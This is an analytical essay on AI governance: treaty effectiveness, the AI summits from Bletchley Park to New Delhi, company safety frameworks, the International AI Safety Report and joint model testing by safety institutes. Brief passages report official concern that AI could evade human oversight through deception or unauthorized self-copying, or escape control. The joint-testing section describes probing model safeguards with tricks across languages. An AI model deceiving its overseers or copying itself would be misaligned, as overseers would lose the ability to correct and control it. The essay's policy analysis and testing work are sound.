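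These results are weaker evidence of failure than the study's title, "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects", implies. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers may not have studied some treaties well enough to detect a benefit. The method also favors effects that are easy to measure. To compare outcomes as different as trade and child health, the researchers converted each result to a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A treaty that cuts pollution by 10 percent, with a standard error of 6 points, has a z-statistic of 1.7. A treaty that raises trade by 1 percent, with a standard error of 0.25 points, has a z-statistic of 4, although its effect is much smaller. Governments record trade in great detail, so precise measurement could account for part of the exception.

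Countries also choose which treaties to join, and those that already meant to comply may be the first to sign. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply to a critic, Simmons and Hopkins accept that this is a serious problem for estimating a treaty's effects. But they argue that a treaty can both attract cooperative states and constrain them once they join.

Hoffman and colleagues found that, outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, tended to have better results. They found no such association for procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already take seriously, so the penalties may not explain all of the difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without an enforcement mechanism, perhaps because a trading partner that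 feels cheated can retaliate anyway.

Effects were largest in studies that measured them from the signing of a treaty. Studies that measured from ratification found much smaller effects, and those that measured from entry into force found none. Poirier concludes that the negotiation itself, with its publicity and contact between governments, may matter more than the resulting law. If so, dialogue produces part of the effect credited to treaties. But governments may also change their policies before signing because they expect to be bound, and the timing alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

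The synthesis did not compare treaties with dialogues, and non-binding agreements can have just as little effect. In 2010 WHO's members adopted a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* covers four high-income countries and reports that most of the officials and experts consulted saw no significant change in policy or regulation resulting from the code, either after eleven months or after four years.

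### Why states keep most of their promises

States generally comply with the treaties they sign, even when nobody enforces them. In the early 1990s, a group of scholars including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes concluded that penalties were mostly irrelevant. They argued that states break rules because the text is ambiguous, they lack money or staff, or circumstances have changed, so the right responses are consultation, technical help and openness. This explanation fits some of the poorest countries in the health reviews quite well.

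Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, objected that states mostly sign treaties they can easily keep. They imagined a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals, counts no more mistakes than before and decides that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestra has switched to easier music. Judging a treaty therefore requires knowing its depth, which is how much it changes what states would otherwise have done.

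Their model shows why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. Each would gain by secretly keeping its own tariff high, and the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the agreed cut gets larger. The only deterrent is that the other country will raise its tariffs again for a time. In their example, two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 percent.

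The history of arms control gives some support to doubts about treaties. The SALT II agreement of 1979 was easy to comply with partly because it allowed the superpowers' combined nuclear arsenals to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and its members broke it repeatedly. Japan did so systematically and often in secret, and the United States failed to detect most of the violations. Even when American officials knew or suspected that a rival was cheating, domestic politics limited their response, so better monitoring alone would not have been enough.

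In trade, enforcement strengthened as agreements deepened. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorized retaliation only once. Since 1995 the World Trade Organization's rules have made authorization automatic unless every member objects.

The main exceptions are the nuclear and conventional arms treaties from the end of the Cold War, which required deep cuts without penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing and would probably have cut its arsenal anyway. That is plausible, but it also shows that the theory is hard to refute, because nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty.

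### How banks enforce voluntary standards

Governments can also impose penalties without a treaty. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering, and the task force later took on terrorist financing. Its 40 recommendations are not binding. Officials from other countries evaluate each member's laws and how well those laws work in practice, and the full membership then debates the findings. A country with serious deficiencies that agrees to a plan for fixing them goes on a public "grey list". The worst cases go on a "black list", which in 2025 consisted of Iran, Myanmar and North Korea.

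The task force cannot fine anyone. A listing hurts a country mostly through the way banks respond. If an importer in a grey-listed country wants to pay a supplier in dollars, the importer's bank has to send the payment through a larger bank abroad, whose regulators expect it to take the listing into account. The larger bank may ask for more documents, charge more, or decide that a small market is not worth the trouble and close the account. Foreign investors also become more cautious. Local banks and companies then have a strong reason to press their government to do what the task force wants.

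The political scientist Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listing by the Financial Action Task Force made countries more likely to adopt laws against terrorist financing that met its standards. She attributed this to pressure from markets. Kida and Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced capital flows into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP. Listed countries start with weak laws, so they have more room to improve, which may make the effect on laws look larger than it was.

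In September 2001, the UN Security Council issued a binding order for every state to criminalize terrorist financing. Many governments were slow to pass adequate laws until being listed for falling short of a voluntary standard threatened their access to foreign banks. The voluntary standard had the stronger effect because breaking it had worse consequences.

Most of this was probably tactical adjustment. A finance minister can want the country off a list without believing that terrorists use its banks. Some banks have also responded by cutting off charities and money transfer services in poor countries, which the task force did not intend. The pressure works poorly against the countries that matter most to the financial system. In 2016 evaluators gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but the task force never listed it.

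### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer is a treaty, but much of its success came from regular expert assessment. In 1987 governments agreed that industrialized countries would halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. The treaty required them to review its controls at least every four years using reports from expert panels. The first reports came out in 1989, and in 1990 governments decided to phase out CFCs by 2000. In 1992, after the second set of reports, they moved the deadline to 1996.

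The panels covered science, environmental effects and technology. The technology experts included engineers from companies that used CFCs, who could tell negotiators which uses already had a substitute and when others would. Governments could therefore commit to a deadline with a fair idea of what meeting it would involve. They probably learned a good deal about both the damage and the cost of preventing it.

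The procedure for changing the rules also helped. A two-thirds majority can tighten the controls on a chemical that the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member without a new ratification. In practice members have decided by consensus, but a government that knows it can be outvoted has less reason to hold out. In the IPCC, by contrast, a few governments have delayed a publication schedule for more than two years.

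Downs and colleagues used the Montreal Protocol as an example of a shallow treaty. They noted that most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification, and they cited an estimate by the economist Scott Barrett that the treaty might have achieved little more than governments would have done on their own. They were writing in 1996, before developing countries had to phase out CFCs and before governments agreed in 2016 to extend the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that had replaced many of the banned chemicals. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett gave more credit to the treaty's incentives. Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so staying out became expensive once most countries had joined. Since the early 1990s, a fund has also paid developing countries for the extra cost of complying.

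Scientists could also detect cheating. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and the next year they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell. The researchers didn't need anyone's permission to measure the gas in the air. An AI training run leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere, and powerful AI has no harmless substitute for companies to sell.

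### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The only binding international treaty specifically about AI, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is not yet in force. It opened for signature on September 5, 2024. According to Wahl, in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, it needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three by Council of Europe members. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not China. Only the European Union had ratified it, on May 15, 2026.

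The convention would do little about the risks of frontier AI even if it were in force. Its text excludes national defense and lets members exempt activities that protect their national security (Council of Europe, 2024). It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. Much of what a company does with a new model before release would therefore fall outside it. Each member may either apply the convention's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" instead. Within two years of joining, members must report on what they have done, and they meet to discuss problems, but the convention sets no penalties.

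On ratifying the convention, the European Union declared that it would apply it to companies through its own AI Act, adopted in 2024. The EU, the first party to join, had therefore already done most of what it promised, as Downs and colleagues would expect of a shallow treaty. The convention may still be useful as a framework that members can add to later, as the parties to WHO's tobacco treaty did with a protocol on illicit trade. But that protocol took six years after its adoption to enter into force, according to *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*.

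### The argument over binding rules for AI

Supporters of binding limits argue that companies and governments gain by racing even when they understand the danger. More than 200 prominent figures, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, and to enforce those limits robustly. Governments look likely to miss that deadline. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and track the chips used for it.

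The US government opposes international control of AI on principle. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. Others doubt that rivals would comply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that authoritarian countries would keep building AI if companies in democracies stopped, and that there was no meaningful way to enforce an agreement on them.

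The strength of that objection depends largely on verification. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that frontier AI should be easier to monitor than nuclear material in one respect. Training requires huge data centers, and many steps in making the chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas each item on the main nuclear export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Baker and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, concluded in 2025 that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI through security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and human sources such as whistleblowers. They also warned that many of these tools did not exist yet or had never been tested under pressure.

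Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computing power. If better algorithms let developers do the same with fewer chips, a fixed limit on computing power would allow more capable systems every year. A treaty would need a mechanism for tightening the limit quickly, like the Montreal Protocol's.

Treaties are also slow, and negotiations can fail. Talks on a treaty to end plastic pollution broke down, which *Navigating the plastic crisis* attributes partly to a weakening commitment to the common good. Belfield accepts that institutions like those for nuclear energy may take decades to build, but thinks governments can start with what they have. Government safety institutes would first test models together. The AI summits would then agree on safeguards, and an international agency would eventually monitor and inspect. Finally, countries without certified regulation would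 lose access to advanced chips. This would resemble the bankers' pressure on listed countries, but it would do little to restrain the United States, whose companies design most of those chips.

On this view, dialogue prepares the way for a treaty. But early steps can be reversed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked an executive order that was one of the American measures Belfield hoped to build on.

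The opposite worry is that dialogue lets governments put off making rules. Meetings take up the time of the few officials who understand the subject. They also let ministers look active, which reduces the pressure to accept binding commitments. If the forum works by consensus, a government that wants no rules can stay in it and block them.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons are the strongest case for treaties over dialogues. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a convention on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus. By the end of 2025 they had agreed on no binding limits. In May 2025 UN Secretary-General António Guterres again called for a treaty by 2026. Campaigners such as Human Rights Watch want to move the negotiations to a forum where no single country has a veto. The landmine ban is a good precedent for this. In 1996 governments frustrated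 with the same convention's slow progress on landmines began separate talks, and about 14 months later they had a treaty banning them.

The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban. Governments that block a treaty in Geneva would probably refuse to sign one negotiated elsewhere, so the Geneva dialogue may not be causing the delay. The landmine ban was still worthwhile without the largest military powers because it reduced the use of mines in many other countries. But a limit on frontier AI that left out the United States and China would cover very little of the danger.

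Treaties can also serve as an excuse, if Poirier and Hoffman are right about why repressive governments sign them. The best evidence that a dialogue was delaying rules would be governments refusing to negotiate on the grounds that the dialogue was still going on, especially if they had earlier been willing to negotiate.

### Which problems need enforcement

Some parts of AI policy are mainly coordination problems. If governments agree on what counts as a serious AI incident, or on a common way to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon, few gain much by using a different definition or test. They may still slant the results they report, but the agreement itself doesn't need penalties. A dialogue can produce such an agreement faster than a treaty can, and can revise it as the technology changes.

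A promise to delay a powerful model, or to stop training above some limit, is different because a government could gain a great deal by breaking it while others kept theirs. Evidence alone may not persuade a government to keep such a promise, as in the earlier example of a state that would bear only half the loss from a disaster. There must also be a way to detect cheating and a penalty that outweighs the gain from it. The promise does not have to be a treaty, as the Financial Action Task Force shows, but banks and chip suppliers can put far more pressure on small countries than on the two leading AI powers.

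If the United States or China cheated on a treaty, the most obvious penalty would be that the other resumed racing. In the tariff model, that kind of threat supports only fairly shallow agreements. A deeper agreement would need further penalties, perhaps in trade, or both governments would have to believe they would gain less by cheating. Dialogue could help change that belief. If both governments came to think that a particular kind of system was likely to escape anyone's control, they would no longer see an advantage in building it first.

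## The AI summits, the International AI Safety Report and joint testing

The AI summits are the most prominent place where governments could persuade one another that racing to build powerful AI is a mistake. Ministers, and often heads of government, have met with the leaders of the main AI companies four times since 2023. The fifth summit is due in Geneva on June 21–22, 2027. The series has no charter, fixed membership or permanent staff, so each host largely decides whom to invite and what to discuss.

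### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and limited it to the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the time. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that such systems could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) quotes Kamala Harris, then US vice president, as saying there that the priority was to "consider and address the full spectrum of AI risk". The governments also commissioned a scientific report on the evidence. A smaller group, without China, backed a separate statement on testing new models.

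The Seoul summit of May 2024 gave innovation and inclusivity the same standing as safety, but the most specific passages in its texts were about danger. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the texts. In one, ministers recognized that AI could pose severe risks by helping people make chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, whether through deception or by copying itself without permission. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed. China took part in the talks but did not sign, according to The Independent.

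France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit and added subjects such as jobs and culture. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the broad program made consensus harder but helped France attract investors, who promised more than €109 billion. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the final statement. DW (2025) reports that US Vice President JD Vance warned of "excessive regulation" and told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". The British government, by contrast, agreed with much of the text but found that it did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*.

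India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, the first in a developing country. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". The United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed the declaration. The official text, Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi (February 18)* (2026), covers access to computing power, skills, science and energy use. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Its closest reference to either is a statement that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important".

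| Summit | Main text from governments | Endorsers | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | 29 | None of the leading AI powers |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement on safety, innovation and inclusivity | 28 | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | 61 | United States, United Kingdom |
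| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on sharing the benefits of AI | 89 | None of the leading AI powers |

The New Delhi figure comes from the embassy's list, which has 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Other counts range from 88 to 91.

The number of endorsers has tripled since Bletchley Park, while the texts have come to include less about danger. The increase does not mean that more governments have been persuaded. The United States rejected the Paris text and accepted one a year later that committed it to even less, so the text probably changed more than the American position did. The contrast between Harris and Vance also reflects a change of administration rather than learning. Many developing countries had good reason to welcome the broader agenda, because they build no frontier systems and their main worry may be that they will have no access to them.

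The safety agenda quickly lost momentum, as a promise on risk thresholds shows. After the Seoul summit, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced an agreement to work on shared thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model would be too dangerous without safeguards. The ministers had stated only an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contained such thresholds.

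### National safety institutes

Since the Bletchley Park summit, several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo by Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), counts the British and American institutes among the summits' early achievements. The memo has 30 authors, several of whom had a stake in the series. Henry de Zoete advised the British prime minister on AI at the time of Bletchley Park, Yoshua Bengio chairs the scientific report that the summit commissioned, and two authors worked at Google DeepMind. Organizers of earlier summits also joined a workshop for the memo.

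The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had set up in April 2023, before it announced the summit. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the institute a week before the summit opened. Harris announced the American one during the summit, two days after President Biden had signed an executive order on AI. Both governments were already building expertise in AI, but the summit gave them a deadline for announcing something, which probably sped up their work and may have made the institutes more ambitious.

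The summits more plausibly contributed to the institutes that came later. Japan opened one in February 2024, and Canada and South Korea followed in November. In Seoul, leaders had promised to support such institutes and link them. A government that wanted to join the group needed an institute to represent it, and it could copy an existing one. These governments may have been imitating others rather than learning. But even an institute founded for prestige employs people who can read a test result and explain it to a minister, so it may help the government learn later.

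The British institute survived a change of government in 2024. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on crime and national security. The Trump administration kept the American institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names, but much of their technical work has continued.

### What companies promised in Seoul

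The summits' most concrete product was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen AI developers signed in Seoul and four more joined later. According to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. In it, the company had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and say what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

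By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American nonprofit that tests AI models, names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The 12 also exclude IBM, which had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories had kept the promise. Nine of the 11 American signatories had published a framework, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. American companies build most of the leading models and get more scrutiny from the press and campaigners, which may explain the difference better than the Seoul summit does.

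Some of the frameworks would have existed anyway. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), three companies already had detailed policies when they signed: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR's *Published company policies* dates Anthropic's to September 2023, before the Bletchley Park summit. That does not fully rule out the summits' influence, because Britain had announced its meeting in June and was asking companies about their safety policies beforehand.

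Of the 17 signatories that had no such policy at the time of the Seoul summit, nine later published one. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February 2025, just as the deadline arrived. They could have chosen any month, so the timing is good evidence that the summit caused them to publish when they did. Velasco and colleagues add that the summits gave safety teams inside companies more influence. They give no example, but the claim is plausible because an employee who wants a policy written can point to a public promise with a deadline.

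Publishing a framework is much easier than writing one that constrains the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

| Promise made in Seoul | What Stelling and colleagues found |
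|---|---|
| Set thresholds that make it possible to tell whether a model has crossed them | Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" |
| Explain what happens when a model reaches a threshold | Ten of 12 scored at least 50% on procedures for deciding whether to proceed, but most left steps such as pausing development to their own discretion |
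| Give public reasons for changing the approach | Some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification |
| Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | No company promised to let outside evaluators report without interference |

The companies may not have broken the last promise, because "if at all" lets a company comply by saying that outsiders have no role. The commitments likewise allow the discretion found in the frameworks.

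The scores need some caution because Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, the nonprofit that designed the standard they used, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgment. They also looked only at what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than its documents require. Companies have revised their frameworks since then, Anthropic alone five times in the first half of 2026. But the low scores are not just the result of an impossible standard, since a company that copied the best practice found among the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

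Almost none of this looks like persuasion. The companies that wrote good frameworks mostly employed people who were already worried, and those that ignored the deadline suffered no penalty. For most of the other companies, the promise worked as social pressure does in Johnston's account. It got them to publish a document on time but had much less effect on its contents.

### From company promises to law

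Some governments have since made such frameworks compulsory. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Companies can show compliance by signing a code of practice, completed in July 2025, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish one. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

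Velasco and colleagues say that the code built on commitments from the summits. Its method probably did, since the code asks for much the same things as the Seoul text, including thresholds and planned safeguards. But the decision to regulate did not, because the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and lawmakers agreed on duties for the most powerful models in December 2023, five months before Seoul.

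The California case is similar. In February 2024 a state senator introduced a bill that would have required developers to write and follow safety protocols. The governor vetoed it that September, and SB 53 became law a year later. The idea of requiring protocols therefore predates the Seoul commitments, but by 2025 most of the large developers had published a framework, so they could hardly tell legislators that writing one was impractical. This resembles the entrapment that Risse described, except that here companies were constrained by their own earlier statements.

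If the summits contributed to these laws, they did so mainly by making a new requirement look ordinary. That may matter a good deal, because the laws reach companies that a promise did not. Mistral AI, for example, missed the Seoul deadline but signed the European code. Meta, however, met the deadline and then refused to sign the code. Basing law on documents that companies write for themselves also carries a risk, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to keep it vague.

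### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, is the nearest thing the summits have to an IPCC assessment. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs it. According to Bommasani, 96 experts contributed to the first full edition, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. Including administrative staff, more than a hundred people worked on it for many months.

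The nominated advisers comment on drafts, but the independent experts under Bengio have full discretion over the content, and no government approves the text. In the IPCC, a delegation can hold up a summary over a single sentence. A passage showing that one country's companies had caused most of the serious incidents would therefore have a better chance of staying in the AI report than it would under IPCC rules.

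The drawback is that governments have less reason to feel bound by the conclusions. A minister who nominated an adviser has not accepted the report's findings, and the adviser may not have told the minister about them. The loss may be small, since approval of the IPCC's 1.5°C report did little to bind the United States.

The writers also have more freedom in choosing evidence, because they do not require studies to be peer reviewed. According to Bommasani, they judge a source by its originality, its impact and how openly it discusses its methods, its limitations and opposing views. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites documents by Amazon, Google DeepMind and Naver as well as work by nonprofits such as METR and SaferAI. Much of what anyone knows about frontier models comes from such sources, and waiting for journals would make the report obsolete. But companies want their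 systems to look good, and unreviewed sources can mislead even a careful assessment, as the IPCC's glacier error showed.

Even a yearly report can fall behind. The writers finished the first full edition in early December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had scored far higher than earlier models on some hard reasoning tests, and Bengio had to add a note about the results before publication. The team has since published short updates between editions, which the IPCC does not do for its full reports. The first update, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the second, in November, covered safeguards.

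Bommasani thinks the report is the best summary of evidence available for AI policy but doesn't regard it as a way to form a scientific consensus. The report records where experts already agree, whereas the IPCC repeatedly brings its authors together to argue out their differences. Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, take on the task of forming a consensus, partly because the summits are too entangled in politics. A minister who reads only that experts disagree about whether AI could escape human control learns that the question is open, but not why or what evidence would settle it.

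### Have officials used the report?

Governments have said that they would use the International AI Safety Report. In Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the European Union said they intended to use such assessments to "guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". This is weak evidence that they actually use the report, because it is a public statement.

Better evidence comes from California. In 2024 the governor asked a group of academics for advice on frontier AI, and their June 2025 report adopted the International AI Safety Report's division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects. SB 53 followed three months later. Adopting the same categories is the kind of evidence needed to show that the international report had influence. But Bommasani, one of the lead writers of the advice, would have known the literature anyway. The overlap also shows only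 that the advisers found the international report useful, not that it influenced the legislature, which had been working on the subject since before the first full edition came out.

The summits have made less use of the report over time. Ministers in Seoul noted the interim version and promised to work together on future ones. The second full edition came out the same month as the New Delhi summit, but the summit's declaration does not mention it. Time magazine reported that the United States had declined to back that edition, although it had supported the first.

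No government is known to have changed its position on a risk because of the report, though some may have. An official who became more worried after reading it would probably have said so in an internal memo, and such memos are rarely public so soon. Elections more easily explain the obvious changes of position, such as the American one. The report may also have its main effect on people who were not at the summits, such as civil servants in smaller countries without their own institute, who need a reliable summary.

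### What the joint tests found

The safety institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

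The network's most useful work has been a series of joint tests. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first test in 2024, on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. It covered the model's academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts when summarizing a text, and its abilities in several languages. The members mainly wanted to learn what made such tests hard to reproduce.

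Singapore led a larger exercise in early 2025. Institutes tested two openly available models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. They tested whether the models would help with crimes, reveal private information or infringe copyright, and whether tricks could get around their safeguards. People and an AI model both judged the answers, and their judgments sometimes differed. The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others.

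Such disagreement can change a result. Suppose institutes in two countries give the same model the same 100 dangerous requests. It refuses 80 and fully answers 8. In the other 12 cases, it says that it cannot help but then gives part of the answer. If the first institute counts these 12 as refusals and the second counts them as failures, they will report failure rates of 8 and 20 percent. A government that saw only those two figures might conclude that the model was much less safe in the second country, although it behaved identically in both.

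The exercise led the network to recommend translations that suit the local culture, clearer guidelines for human judges, and more rigorous checks on the instructions given to AI judges. A third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led tests on cybersecurity. Because methods for testing agents were new, the participants concentrated on problems with the tests and drew few conclusions about the models.

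This is probably the clearest case of learning in the summit process. The institutes' staff found out that their results depended on choices they had not agreed on, and they carried the lessons into the next exercise. This was simple learning in Nye's sense, and it met little resistance because no institute gains from a test that others cannot reproduce. It is less certain that the institutes changed their practice at home. The best evidence would be an institute that rewrote its pre-release tests of new models, but institutes disclose few details of those tests.

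The network's reports on the second and third exercises list nine participants, not including the United States. The exercises can improve testing methods without American participation. But American companies make most of the leading models, and a common test is less useful if the government with the most influence over those companies does not use it.

### Geneva and the future of the series

Velasco and colleagues wrote their memo before the Paris summit, after two fairly successful meetings in the series. They credited much of that success to the regular schedule, because a promise made at one summit came due at the next. They also saw risks that new forums were competing for ministers' attention and that later hosts might know less about advanced AI than Britain did.

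They mainly recommended that the series keep its focus on governing advanced AI, since no other forum was devoted to it. They proposed two tracks. Countries with significant AI capabilities and the leading companies would discuss safety in the first, while a wider group would discuss public benefits in the second. Countries in the first track would bid to host, and the previous, current and next hosts would plan together. A small permanent team would keep the records, and officials would meet between summits to check whether participants had kept their promises. Not every author agreed with every proposal.

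So far, events have gone against the main recommendation. The summits in Paris and New Delhi both moved further away from the topic of advanced AI, and the promise of shared thresholds lapsed, with no body responsible for following it up. The advice may still have been right, but it assumed that the leading countries wanted a forum on safety, and by February 2025 the most important of them had said plainly that it did not.

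The plans for Geneva bring back some of the earlier agenda. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office OFCOM, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and sets two priorities, prosperity and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is leading preparations, which include a series of public meetings. The government expects the summit to cost nearly 6 million francs and says that sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or the political results, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

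Swiss politicians disagree about how much the summit should try to achieve. Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026) reports that Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, said in July 2026 that international governance of AI was a good thing if it was "minimal". Andrey (2026), a Green member of parliament, argues in the column *Parldigi direkt* that the Geneva summit should produce independent capacity to test models and an international basis, like those for nuclear energy and major banks, for dealing with extreme risks. Andrey says that members of every parliamentary group backed a motion demanding more ambition and money, and that the government has asked parliament to accept it.

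Switzerland cannot make other governments want such an outcome, but as host it can decide whether to put earlier promises on the agenda. In the speech *From New Delhi to Geneva*, a senior Swiss official promised to build on the results of all four previous summits (Schneider, 2026). The most direct way would be to ask the eight companies without a proper framework, and the ministers who promised thresholds in Seoul, what became of their commitments. The United Arab Emirates will host the summit in 2028, and two of the 20 signatories, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, are based there. One has published its framework, but the other had not by the end of 2025.

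## The UN dialogue on AI and the US–China talks

The United Nations has tried to set up a steadier forum than the AI summits. General Assembly resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus in August 2025, created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presents its findings. Every member state can take part in the Dialogue. The United States and China have meanwhile begun their own talks, which exclude other countries but involve the two governments with the most power over frontier AI.

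### How the UN chose its panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They assess published research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts rather than doing new research. Each year they write a summary that should inform policy without prescribing it, and they can also publish short briefs on single topics. The resolution excludes military uses of AI from the panel's work and the Dialogue.

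More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN's scientific panel on AI. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution creating the panel pass without a vote, so a government's joining a consensus at the UN is weak evidence that it supports the result.

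Governments appoint the panel's members but do not approve what they write. In that respect the panel is closer to the International AI Safety Report than to the IPCC. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the safety report, also sits on the panel, so a warning that appears in both the panel's work and the safety report should not be counted as two fully independent opinions.

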